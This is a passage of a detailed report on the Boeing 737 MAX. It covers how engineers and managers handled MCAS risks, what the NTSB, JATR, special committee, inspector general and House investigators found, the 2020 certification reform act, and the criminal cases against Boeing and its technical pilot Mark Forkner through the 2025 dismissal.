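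Forkner, a technical pilot, belonged to a training organization in Boeing's services business, and neither Teal nor Leverkuhn knew who his boss was. Teal expected the pilots' organization to pass on word of the MCAS redesign, and Leverkuhn expected the chief pilot's office to do it. No single manager was responsible for both the redesign and the person who had to describe it to the FAA, which makes it easier to believe that Forkner was never told.

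But employees did raise other concerns through this structure. Teal ran a weekly technical review board. Late in the program, Forkner came to risk reviews about once a month to discuss two other new features that might require more training, and he also emailed Teal directly. According to Ewbank, the engineers who wanted synthetic airspeed took their case to Teal too. An engineer who considered the single sensor dangerous had several ways to reach him. Leverkuhn did have the engineering leaders reporting to him for much of the program, but he knew no more about the sensor than Teal did.

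### The training goal

Leverkuhn told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that losing Level B training was one of about half a dozen risks he tracked for the whole program, and that Muilenburg would have seen it on a chart at several briefings between 2015 and 2017. Teal said he had never raised the risk with senior executives because he considered it very low. Leverkuhn also rated the risk as low, but evidently thought the consequences serious enough to report. Both said they knew of no analysis of what losing Level B would cost Boeing.

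Leverkuhn had a clock installed in a conference room to count down to the first flight, and he said it was meant to generate excitement. The program also had a mantra about "the value of a day." WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that the House investigation found employees were under intense pressure over cost and schedule. Such pressure makes people less willing to reopen a decision, though nobody has tied the clock to a particular warning.

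Teal's interview also suggests why he listed MCAS among the threats to Level B in 2013, although he later recalled no such concern. Changing the flight controls for MCAS meant that Boeing had to meet newer regulations, which might require a separate roll alerting system. That system might in turn require more training. On this account, the extra training would have been for the alerting system rather than for MCAS itself.

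The goal explains well why Boeing did not adopt synthetic airspeed or act on the doubt about pilots' trim skills. It explains much less well why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing could probably have made MCAS compare two sensors without changing much that pilots saw or did, and none of the published replies to the engineers' questions in 2015 and 2016 mentions training.

### Confident answers and a settled rating

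Those replies were reassuring and mostly quick. People on a large program have to rely on colleagues who know a system better, and someone who gets a clear answer has little reason to take the matter to a manager. The question about the single sensor sounds settled in Leverkuhn's testimony to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. He said he had learned, while preparing to testify, that someone had asked about the sensor and that Boeing had decided it was the right design.

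But misplaced confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the participants in the June 2016 review meeting knew that a failed sensor could activate MCAS, and the ten-second result stayed in the coordination sheets for years.

The engineers accepted both facts because they had rated the failure as hazardous and so treated a slow pilot response as an exception that training would prevent. Teal told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Boeing was now reviewing the hazard assessments for its 777X by asking whether pilots could detect, diagnose and manage a failure. He said Boeing had asked the same questions about the MAX and accepted the assumptions behind the answers.

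This explanation fits the messages about how MCAS could fail better than any of the others. Managers expected to hear about disagreements, and once the specialists had agreed on a rating, they had none to report. The explanation does not account for how the specialists came to agree in 2012, so soon after the ten-second trial, or excuse them for keeping the rating after the March 2016 redesign.

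## How accident investigators, auditors and Congress used the documents

Seven official inquiries into the MAX published their findings between September 2019 and December 2022. Only the House investigation relied heavily on Boeing's internal messages. The others worked mainly from safety analyses, flight recorders and briefings, and reached much the same technical diagnosis. The messages added evidence of what employees had known and why they described MCAS as they did. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation chose not to read the messages.

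| Published | Inquiry | Task | Central finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2019 | NTSB | Advise the FAA on certification | Boeing had not considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots |
| Oct. 2019 | Joint Authorities Technical Review | Review the certification of the flight controls | The FAA had only a fragmented picture of MCAS |
| Oct. 2019 | Indonesian investigators | Explain the Lion Air crash | MCAS acted on a miscalibrated sensor, and the crew did not know of the system |
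| Jan. 2020 | Special committee | Improve certification | Boeing and the FAA followed the process, and delegation works |
| June 2020 | Inspector general | Establish the history of the certification | FAA certification engineers did not hear of key MCAS changes |
| Sept. 2020 | House majority staff | Investigate Boeing and the FAA | Faulty assumptions, concealment and weak oversight |
| Dec. 2022 | Ethiopian investigators | Explain the flight 302 crash | A production defect probably caused the sensor to fail |

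### What investigators found without the messages

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) drew on the preliminary accident reports, parts of Boeing's safety analysis for the stabilizer, and information from Boeing. It cited no internal emails and did not mention the 2012 simulator trial. It could therefore show that three airline crews had not reacted as Boeing assumed, but not that Boeing had seen one of its own pilots react too slowly years earlier.

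The trial would have strengthened the board's case but probably would not have changed its seven recommendations. The board wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that might accompany a failure, and wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It also called for tested methods of predicting how pilots respond, and for cockpit systems that show a crew which action comes first. The industry had known of the problem since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

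The Joint Authorities Technical Review saw more material. Former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart led the panel, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. After briefings from FAA and Boeing staff, the panel spent two weeks examining compliance documents and data that Boeing held. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), based its findings on these technical records but still raised several objections directly relevant to the single sensor.

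Boeing applied a factor of a thousand to failures outside the normal flight envelope. The limit for a hazardous failure was one in ten million, so with this factor the failure itself only had to be rarer than one in 10,000. The panel called this "not a standard industry approach". In its view, the FAA's figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating how often a failure would be dangerous.

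Suppose again that a vane gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. Without the factor, that rate is a hundred times the limit for a hazardous failure. Relying on a single sensor would then have been hard to justify, even if Boeing was right not to rate the failure as catastrophic.

The panel also questioned how Boeing had shown that pilots could recover from a mistrim. The test assumed three seconds of unwanted trim at 0.2 degrees per second, a total of 0.6 degrees. At MCAS's faster rate, three seconds would have produced 0.81 degrees, and a full activation of the redesigned system produced 2.5 degrees.

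Boeing denied that MCAS was an anti-stall system, but the panel could not rule out that MCAS and related functions served as one. Under FAA guidance, a single failure should not be able to falsely activate such a system. If MCAS was an anti-stall system, its reliance on one sensor conflicted with that guidance, whatever hazard rating Boeing gave it.

The panel attributed the FAA's poor understanding of MCAS largely to how information reached the agency. Boeing sent only a summary of its hazard assessment, too late for the FAA to influence the design. The details stayed in Boeing's internal coordination sheets, where engineers had recorded the ten-second result.

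Authorized representatives (ARs) could have passed on such details, but Boeing's procedures discouraged it. An AR with a question first had to try to resolve it within Boeing's certification unit. Boeing allowed direct contact with FAA engineers only on narrow technical points, and the AR then had to submit a summary of the conversation. The panel also saw "signs of undue pressure" on ARs.

Some news reports overstated the panel's findings. An Associated Press story on MarketBeat, *Group finds aircraft approval process safe despite crashes* (2020), said the panel found that Boeing made MCAS more powerful "without telling the FAA". The panel wrote that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS" and that Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff.

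The Transportation Department's inspector general supported the panel's more careful version. Courthouse News reports that its auditors found FAA certification engineers had not been told of the changes to MCAS, although FAA staff involved in flight tests had. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020), the auditors also concluded that Boeing had not reported the scope of the changes or their possible effects on safety.

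The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) described its first report on the 737 MAX as informational and made no recommendations in it. A separate inquiry by Senate Commerce Committee staff found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the auditors' review.

The accident investigators were mostly working on questions that recorder data, parts and maintenance records could help answer, but emails from Boeing's design offices could not. Indonesian investigators had to work out how a badly calibrated sensor had reached the Lion Air aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they rejected a mechanic's photographs of the repair because the pictures showed a different aircraft. Ethiopian investigators later disagreed with US and French investigators over whether a bird or a production defect had disabled the sensor in the second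 crash.

### The special committee and the defense of delegation

Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao announced the special committee in spring 2019. Two of its five members, Lee Moak, a former airline pilot and union president, and Darren McDew, a retired Air Force general, co-chaired it. Between June and November, the committee interviewed FAA staff, Boeing engineers and test pilots, unions, trade associations and Airbus.

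The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, describes the committee's approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and its mandate as gathering information, "not find fault". The report came out on 16 January 2020, a week after Boeing made its employees' messages public. Moak told reporters that it was outside the committee's remit "to look at or investigate email traffic", according to FOX 4 News' *Panel finds FAA followed procedures in approving Boeing Max*.

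The committee found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, and that delegation was an "appropriate and effective tool". It warned that dismantling the system could make flying less safe. It asked a wide range of experts whether the MAX would have been safer if the FAA had certified it as a new aircraft instead of an update of the 737, and all of them said no.

The committee argued that its approach let specialists speak freely. This is an advantage, because witnesses who fear blame tend to say little. But people often describe a process as it is supposed to work, and the committee had no internal messages to check their accounts against. For example, it repeated the view that an MCAS malfunction would look like a runaway stabilizer, without mentioning the ten-second result.

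The special committee was also weak on pressure within Boeing. MarketBeat reports that Moak said it had found no evidence of pressure on Boeing's employees, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review had reported signs of it three months earlier. The review had also noted that the FAA's interviews with ARs led to a formal finding on undue pressure, which Boeing had to correct. The committee's written advice was more cautious than Moak's remark, recommending that the FAA and industry address concerns about "potential undue pressure".

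Although it praised the system, it also recommended that the FAA review the combined effect of many small changes to an aircraft and require manufacturers to have formal safety management systems. It also wanted tests that included several failures at once, flown by pilots similar to the airline crews who would use the aircraft.

Republicans on the House Transportation Committee welcomed the report. Sam Graves, their senior member, said it "clearly dispels the narrative" that the certification system was broken and needed rebuilding, according to Air Freight News' *Senators Sam Graves & Garret Graves comment on expert review* (2020), whose title wrongly calls the two House members senators. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Chao that the report fell short. One critic said the report read as if "pre-crash industry lobbyists" had written it.

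When the inspector general's timeline appeared that summer, Sam Graves and Garret Graves said it showed that the FAA had followed its process. But they accepted that the FAA and Boeing had to reevaluate some of their assumptions, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*. House Democrats blamed the certification rules themselves, rather than arguing mainly that Boeing had broken them. The two parties therefore disagreed more about how much change Congress needed to make than about what had happened.

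The special committee had a good case on delegation itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also thought that extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe, as long as the FAA stays closely involved. But it found that the FAA had not been closely involved with MCAS, whereas the special committee called the delegation system "well controlled".

### What the House investigators added

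Representatives DeFazio and Larsen opened the House investigation within days of the second crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure conducted two dozen interviews, held five hearings with more than 20 witnesses, and sent 23 oversight letters, 12 of which requested records. It received 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report is 238 pages long and contains more than six dozen findings. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) groups them under five themes: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, conflicts of interest among authorized representatives (ARs), and Boeing's influence over FAA managers.

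Boeing's internal records mattered most to the findings on concealment and conflicts of interest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could tell from certification documents that the FAA had a fragmented understanding of MCAS, but those documents did not show what Boeing's employees had wanted the FAA to think. The House staff had evidence of that in the 2013 notes on how to describe MCAS and in Forkner's emails about the pilots' manual.

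The records are strong evidence of conflicts of interest. The authorized representatives' handling of the coordination sheets supports the finding that people acting for the FAA had safety information the agency lacked, whatever their reasons for not passing it on.

The evidence of concealment is more mixed. Boeing had described MCAS by name to the FAA and to Southwest, and its engineers may have kept quiet about the slow reaction because they considered the matter settled.

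The committee's announcement also simplified the 2012 trial by describing it as a pilot's response to "uncommanded MCAS activation", although the stabilizer ran for much longer in the trial than it would have in one activation of the original MCAS.

The messages were much less important for working out what was wrong with the aircraft. The first two safety issues on the FAA's (2021) list for the MAX were the use of a single AOA sensor and the repeated MCAS commands. Boeing's engineers had discussed both by June 2016, but investigators could also identify them from the flight data.

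### How the messages became public

The committee sent its first requests for records to Boeing and the FAA on 1 April 2019. The public saw the messages in several stages:

- **October 2019:** Forkner's 2016 chat about the simulator came out. Later that month the committee displayed the December 2015 question about the single sensor at a hearing, and printed the email thread and two coordination sheets in the hearing record.
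- **January 2020:** Boeing released about 150 pages of emails and chats.
- **March 2020:** The committee's Democratic staff published preliminary findings.
- **September 2020:** The committee published its final report, with interview transcripts and other records that the report cites.

The criminal case and the civil suits later made more documents public, but the public record is still a small part of what investigators collected. The January 2020 release contained about one page for every 4,000 that the House committee received. The committee then published records that supported its report rather than the whole collection.

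The published documents do not include a reply to the December 2015 question, the full minutes of the June 2016 review meeting, or any record of someone telling Forkner about the redesign. A document showing whether anyone told him could settle much of the argument about his honesty.

### The limits of the House record

Democratic staff wrote both the preliminary findings and the final report. In January 2020, eight months before the final report, DeFazio and Larsen said they would introduce legislation to take away some or all of Boeing's power to help approve its own aircraft, according to MarketBeat. They had therefore decided on a remedy before their staff had finished gathering evidence or interviewed the two managers who had run the program.

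This is a reason to be careful with the report's adjectives and choice of themes, but a weaker reason to doubt its facts, because readers can check many of the quotations against published records.

Republicans also criticized Boeing and the FAA. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had his staff investigate whistleblower reports for 20 months. They found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service. Those tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the same question that Boeing's 2012 trial had raised.

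A more serious limit is that the documents were selected in hindsight. The report can show that an employee raised a particular doubt, but not how often Boeing's engineers raised doubts about other systems and got the problems fixed. It also doesn't compare the MAX with other aircraft programs, so readers can't judge from it whether the MAX team handled doubts worse than most.

Redactions removed names, job titles and technical figures from many of the published messages. Readers often cannot tell whether an employee was writing to a friend, a specialist or a manager with the power to act, or whether the same person raised a concern twice. The committee's staff knew some of these identities, so readers have to trust the staff's descriptions on those points.

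### What Congress changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as part of a larger spending law. Several of its provisions correspond closely to failures in the MAX program.

The Act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about a new airliner. For any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots, they must explain how it works and how it can fail. MCAS was such a system, so Boeing would have had to explain its reliance on one sensor. It is less certain that the rule would have revealed the ten-second result, because Boeing's engineers had already decided that one slow reaction did not change the hazard rating.

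Other provisions deal with assumptions about pilots. The FAA must examine human factors more closely during certification and train more of its own human factors specialists, according to the expert panel that Congress created under the Act, whose findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had found very few such specialists on the FAA's certification staff, so the agency was poorly placed to question Boeing's assumption that pilots would react in four seconds.

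The Act protects ARs by barring a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with their work for the FAA. It also bars the company from forbidding them to contact the agency. These provisions address barriers that the Joint Authorities Technical Review had found in Boeing's procedures. The Act does not require ARs to report concerns, and those in the MAX program may not have thought they had anything to report.

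Congress relied mainly on safety management systems for reporting within companies, alongside the new whistleblower protections. These systems require a company to collect reports of hazards, assess the risks, act on them and check whether the action worked. Airlines already had to have them, but manufacturers did not.

The FAA proposed the rule on safety management systems in January 2023 and issued it in April 2024, more than three years after Congress asked for it. Manufacturers had until May 2027 to put a full system in place. The main reform of internal reporting was therefore not yet fully binding at the end of 2026, although Boeing already had its own system.

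The Act also calls for a code of ethics stating that safety is the organization's "highest priority". Boeing's April 2022 safety policy said "we make safety our top priority". In August 2023, seven months after the FAA proposed requiring such a statement, Boeing changed the phrase to "safety is our foundation". The FAA panel recorded the change without explaining it. The panel also calculated that product safety had counted for about 4 percent of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022.

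### Whether Boeing's employees trusted the new channels

The expert panel began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. Its members came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines, other manufacturers and universities. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, reviewed seven surveys, and conducted more than 250 interviews.

Boeing set up a reporting program called Speak Up in 2019. The FAA panel found that employees distrusted its promise of anonymity and were confused about which of Boeing's several reporting systems to use. Most preferred to take concerns to their manager. The panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically, and people who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

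Some employees also hesitated to raise safety concerns because the manager who decided their pay and promotion could be responsible for investigating a report from within the same team.

Boeing had reorganized its certification unit to make ARs more independent, and the panel agreed that this left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing used for furloughs. Some ARs said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Others still reported in practice to their old supervisors.

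The panel did not measure how common these experiences were. It relied mainly on interviews, and people with complaints may have spoken more readily than others. Still, it found similar problems at several sites and among both ARs and other staff, so the problems are unlikely to reflect only a few unhappy employees.

The panel recommended that Boeing document and track safety concerns that employees raise informally with managers, and assess each one for risk. This process would have covered Pierson's email asking Campbell to stop the production line, but it might not have covered a passing question like the one asked in December 2015.

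The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and gave the company six months to produce a plan. At a Senate hearing in April 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell pressed Boeing to listen to its frontline employees, according to her office's *Cantwell Stresses Boeing's Need to Strengthen Its Safety Management System* (2024). In September 2024, the FAA accepted every recommendation and said it was tracking the work on each, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

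## The criminal cases against Boeing and its chief technical pilot

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with a single conspiracy, which it attributed to two of the company's technical pilots. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in March 2022. Boeing admitted the facts behind the charge against it, but its case ended in 2025 without a trial or conviction, and no court ever judged the engineers' messages about how MCAS could fail.

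### A charge about training

The Justice Department's *Criminal Information* (2021) accused Boeing of conspiring to defraud the United States from about November 2016 to December 2018. This offence covers an agreement to obstruct a federal agency's lawful work by dishonest means, even if the government loses no money. Here, that work was the FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group's assessment of MCAS for its report on pilot training. Prosecutors cited two emails as steps in the conspiracy. In the first, sent in January 2017, Forkner asked for MCAS to be deleted from the report. The second, sent that July, delivered the finished report to at least two US airlines.

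A company can commit such a crime through its employees. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing accepted responsibility for what the two pilots did because they had acted as part of their jobs and at least partly for Boeing's benefit.

Prosecutors probably left the engineers' emails aside because proving fraud required showing that someone knew a relevant fact and dishonestly kept it from officials. Forkner's chat of November 2016 seemed to show when he learned that MCAS worked at low speeds, and his later emails showed what he told the FAA. The engineers' emails contain a good question, a wrong answer and a misjudged hazard, but nobody in them misleads an official. Even a serious misjudgment is not fraud if the engineer sincerely believes that the failure is manageable.

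Prosecutors accepted that Boeing had also disclosed the wider range of MCAS to FAA staff who judge whether an aircraft is airworthy, a separate group from those who set training. The inspector general had found that this information did not reach certification engineers, but a conspiracy to hide the redesign from the airworthiness staff would have been much harder to prove.

Congress focused heavily on Forkner's first request to remove MCAS from the manual, in March 2016, but the alleged conspiracy began more than seven months later. Prosecutors therefore did not need to show that Forkner knew of the redesign in March, and they did not allege that he did.

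### What Boeing admitted

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but hold off on pursuing it. If Boeing met the terms for three years, prosecutors would ask the court to dismiss the charge. Boeing also signed a statement of facts and promised not to dispute it if the case went to trial.

According to that statement, Forkner and others told the Aircraft Evaluation Group in June 2015 that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was then true. When the group provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016, Forkner noted that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". On 10 November he warned colleagues about a possible change to another part of the flight controls. He wrote that telling regulators of a new difference "would be a huge threat" to the training decision.

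Five days later, after a simulator session, Forkner told a colleague in the chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it was not a lie, since nobody had told the two of them. "Unknowingly" was as useful to prosecutors as "lied", because it marked his earlier statements as honest mistakes and mid-November as the point after which repeating them would be deceptive.

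Boeing also admitted that, around the time of the chat, Forkner asked a senior engineer about MCAS and the engineer confirmed that it could activate outside high-speed wind-up turns. It admitted that when an official from the Aircraft Evaluation Group asked Forkner about the simulator session, he did not mention the wider range, and that on 22 November he proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft report on the grounds that MCAS operated "outside normal operating envelope".

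The engineer's confirmation is the most damaging of these details. Forkner's lawyers suggest he was only complaining about a faulty simulator, but he could hardly have kept believing the simulator was at fault once an engineer had told him the behavior was real. However, Forkner never agreed to this account, which Boeing accepted as part of a deal that kept the company out of court.

The colleague succeeded Forkner as chief technical pilot in July 2018. Boeing admitted that, after the Lion Air crash, he told an FAA official that he had not known of the wider range. He also caused Boeing to give the FAA a misleading presentation on how MCAS was left out of the report. The alleged deception therefore continued after the crash, while the FAA was deciding what pilots needed to know.

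The statement of facts does not mention that MCAS relied on one sensor, that Boeing's engineers had discussed repeated activation, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to stop a runaway. It explains how the FAA's training group came to misunderstand MCAS, but not how Boeing came to build the system as it did.

### The $2.5 billion and the view of senior management

Boeing agreed to a total of $2,513.6 million, in three parts:

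- **Criminal penalty:** $243.6 million.
- **Airlines:** $1,770 million for losses from the grounding, minus whatever Boeing had already paid them.
- **Families:** $500 million for the relatives of those who died, who could accept the money and still sue.

By itself, the penalty, just under 10 percent of the total, only took back what Boeing estimated it had saved because the FAA did not require simulator training. Sentencing guidelines allowed up to twice that amount, $487.2 million, but prosecutors chose the bottom of the range. Teal and Leverkuhn had told House investigators that they knew of no analysis of what losing Level B would cost. Someone at Boeing evidently did work out the cost of simulator training, though perhaps only after the criminal investigation began.

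Prosecutors gave Boeing only partial credit for cooperating, because its response had "frustrated" their investigation for the first six months. They did not require an independent monitor to check its compliance, partly because, they said, the misconduct was not "pervasive across the organization", carried out by many employees, or "facilitated by senior management".

David Calhoun, then chief executive, used this finding to defend the company. According to The Chronicle, he told employees that the conduct did not reflect Boeing's culture or its workforce as a whole. *Were Boeing's Max Woes Really Not Pervasive?*, a BloombergQuint commentary, doubted that two employees could account for the crisis.

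The finding fits the published record on the narrow question of who deceived the training group. No document shows that an executive told Forkner to mislead the FAA or knew that he had. But managers had made Level B a design objective, which could have created a motive for misconduct even if no executive facilitated it. The pilots knew about the objective, and in November 2014 the colleague wrote to Forkner that "nothing" could jeopardize Level B.

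Boeing's reforms also suggest that the problem went beyond two people. By the time of the agreement, it had moved all its engineers under its chief engineer and put the technical pilots in the same organization as the test pilots. Before that, nobody had been clearly responsible for telling Forkner about the redesign.

### Forkner's trial

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. According to the Department of Justice, he faced two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts, each with a maximum of 10 years in prison, and four counts of wire fraud, each with a maximum of 20. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Prosecutors alleged that Forkner hid the change in MCAS from the FAA to save Boeing money, and that airlines then paid tens of millions of dollars for aircraft without having important information.

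In *United States v. Forkner* (2022), Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, who also handled Boeing's case, dismissed the aircraft-parts counts before trial. Prosecutors had called MCAS an aircraft "part" in the Justice Department's *Indictment*, as Boeing had in its agreement. According to AVweb's *Two Charges Against Former Boeing 737 Max Chief Technical Pilot Dismissed*, the government agreed that MCAS was software and did not dispute that software is intangible, so O'Connor ruled that it was not a "part" under the statute.

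The remaining counts alleged that Forkner had caused Boeing to send fraudulent invoices to airlines. Prosecutors needed the chat to establish that he had discovered the change in November 2016, but they also had to show that he deliberately hid it and that his silence was part of a scheme to get the airlines' money. The charge against Boeing had not required a link to a sale.

Forkner denied having learned of the redesign. He also argued that the FAA knew of it anyway, and Boeing's agreement with prosecutors gave this argument some support. O'Connor later wrote that Forkner's central defense was that he was a scapegoat for a broader failure of Boeing's corporate culture. On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted him of all remaining counts.

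The verdict does not settle what Forkner meant in the chat. Jurors may have believed that he was describing a faulty simulator, that he understood the change but did not intend to cheat airlines, or only that prosecutors had not proved their case beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror could also have believed that he misled the FAA and still voted to acquit, because the counts concerned fraud on Boeing's customers.

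The acquittal did not cancel Boeing's admissions, since the company faced a different charge and had agreed that the facts proved that charge beyond a reasonable doubt. But the verdict was awkward because Boeing had accepted guilt for what two employees did, and the jury had acquitted the one whose messages were at the center of the case.

### The families' first challenge

Prosecutors negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families. In February 2020, a representative of families from flight 302 had contacted the Justice Department, which incorrectly replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later apologized for what it called an internal miscommunication.

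The Crime Victims' Rights Act gives victims of federal crimes the right to confer with prosecutors, to be treated fairly, and to receive timely notice of a plea bargain or deferred prosecution agreement. In December 2021, Paul Cassell, a University of Utah law professor, filed three motions under the Act for fifteen families. He describes the motions in *A Crime Victims' Rights Act Challenge*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

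The Justice Department had assumed that people killed in the crashes were not victims of a fraud on the FAA. O'Connor ruled otherwise in October 2022, finding that Boeing's conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the families who brought the claim. The department's official case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records that Boeing appeared in court in January 2023 and pleaded not guilty. Boeing had admitted the facts two years earlier, but its deferred prosecution agreement was not a guilty plea, and the charge was still pending.

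O'Connor's finding tied the deception of the training group to 346 deaths. The finding depends on what FAA officials would have required if they had known more, and on whether those requirements would have helped the crews. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS, an explanation that left out the false sensor readings and the design that made MCAS act on them.

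The families established their status but did not get the remedy they wanted. In February 2023 O'Connor ruled that the department had violated their right to confer through a legal error, not in bad faith, and that he had no power to rewrite the agreement. The Fifth Circuit agreed in December 2023 that courts could not revise the agreement's substance. It called the families' request premature because prosecutors would eventually have to return to court to end the case, and O'Connor would then have to apply the victims' rights law.

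### The breach and the failed guilty plea

On 14 May 2024 the Justice Department notified the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations.

According to JD Supra, prosecutors objected that Boeing had not extended its anti-fraud program to manufacturing and quality, so the breach had little to do with technical pilots. Before Boeing delivers a MAX to a US customer, an employee certifies to the FAA that the aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate, relying on the factory's build records. If those records are incomplete or false, the certification may be false too. Ed Pierson had worried in 2018 about mistakes at Renton that were missing from Boeing's records. The finding made the reliability of factory records part of the criminal case, though it does not prove that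 he was right about particular aircraft.

Boeing denied any breach. It had limited room to argue, because the agreement left the decision to the department's "sole discretion".

In a letter to the families, the Justice Department (2024) said it had told them of its decision at a meeting on 30 June, before telling Boeing. The department and Boeing filed a plea agreement on 24 July. *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (Koenig, 2024) reported that Boeing would plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge and pay a fine of $243.6 million. The headline was premature because the plea still needed O'Connor's approval. According to the Justice Department (2024), Boeing would also spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and its directors would meet the families.

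The families wanted the court to consider a wider account of the crime than the 55 facts that Boeing and the government had agreed on. Ryan (2024), in *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts*, added to those facts on behalf of a group of relatives, who called them a "limited recitation". The families had a fair point about the official statement's scope, but the government had reason to rely on facts that Boeing had already conceded and could not dispute.

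O'Connor rejected the plea on 5 December 2024 as contrary to the public interest, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of independent monitor. A headline collected by the University of Utah attributed the decision to a diversity, equity and inclusion requirement.

### The non-prosecution agreement

The rejection put the case on course for trial, but on 29 May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement, promising to drop the charge in return for money and reforms. Durkin Richer (2025) reports in *Boeing strikes $1.1 billion deal with Justice Department* that the deal was worth more than $1.1 billion, including $445 million for the families.

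The three deals compare as follows:

| Deal | Guilty plea | Criminal fine | Outside oversight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution, Jan. 2021 | No | $243.6 million | None; Boeing reported to prosecutors | Department found a breach |
| Plea agreement, July 2024 | Yes | $243.6 million | Independent monitor, subject to Boeing's veto | O'Connor rejected it |
| Non-prosecution, May 2025 | No | Maximum, according to the department | Consultant chosen by Boeing | O'Connor dismissed the charge |

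The department told O'Connor that the new deal secured "meaningful accountability" and immediate benefits without the uncertainty of a trial. It argued that Boeing might be acquitted, as Forkner had been, and that the company had made progress on compliance.

Some families supported the deal. Others objected that prosecutors had promised, before the judge ruled, not to pursue Boeing, that there was no independent monitor, and that the fine was not really the maximum. They also thought the statute of limitations would prevent a new charge if Boeing broke its promises. One group asked for a special prosecutor. The headline of *Families of 737 Max crash victims push to appoint a special prosecutor* (Yamat and Leff, 2025) describes Boeing as "trying to buy everyone off".

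Boeing (2025) answered in a July brief that relatives of more than 110 of the dead supported the deal or did not oppose it. Its main argument was about who may decide to prosecute. Federal rules require prosecutors to get "leave of court" before dropping a charge, mainly to protect defendants from prosecutors who drop and refile charges to harass them. Boeing wanted the case dropped, and said it knew of no appeals court that had upheld a refusal to dismiss when the defendant agreed to the dismissal.

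Boeing also treated the deal as a contract. The promise not to prosecute was the main thing it had received, and it had already begun to pay. Boeing argued that the court would violate due process if it struck out the promise but left the payments in place. It also argued that a court-appointed prosecutor would take over a power that the Constitution gives to the executive branch.

Boeing added that it had always preserved its claim that it never broke the 2021 agreement, and that it would have asked the court to dismiss the charge on that ground. This gave some support to the department's claim of uncertainty, though Boeing's signed confession would have weakened its position at trial.

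### A judge who disagreed and granted the motion

Judge O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held a hearing on 3 September 2025 and dismissed the charge on 6 November. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he agreed with much of what the objecting families had argued.

O'Connor was most critical of the compliance consultant. The Justice Department had told him a year earlier that Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor. It now proposed to let Boeing hire its own adviser, after Boeing had failed to meet the terms of the first agreement. He concluded that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe.

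He also called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious". Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission of every element of the charge, and Boeing had agreed to let the department decide whether the company had committed a breach.

O'Connor wrote that Forkner's acquittal did not show that Boeing might win, because Forkner had blamed Boeing's culture in his defense and the government's case against the company had the same theme. This argument is less convincing than the point about the confession, because the statement of facts describes two pilots deceiving one FAA group, and the department had said in 2021 that the misconduct was not pervasive. Prosecutors did not turn to wider compliance failures until they alleged the breach.

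O'Connor nevertheless found that he had no authority to refuse. Fifth Circuit precedent required him to presume that prosecutors were acting in good faith unless they had clearly betrayed the public interest, for example by taking a bribe. He could not substitute his own judgment for theirs. The department had given reasons, though he found them weak, and it had consulted the families. A lawyer for more than 60 of the families told him it would be "unfair" to say otherwise. He also refused to appoint a special prosecutor.

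Boeing responded that it would honor the agreement and continue its work on safety, Fortune (2025) reported.

### The appeals

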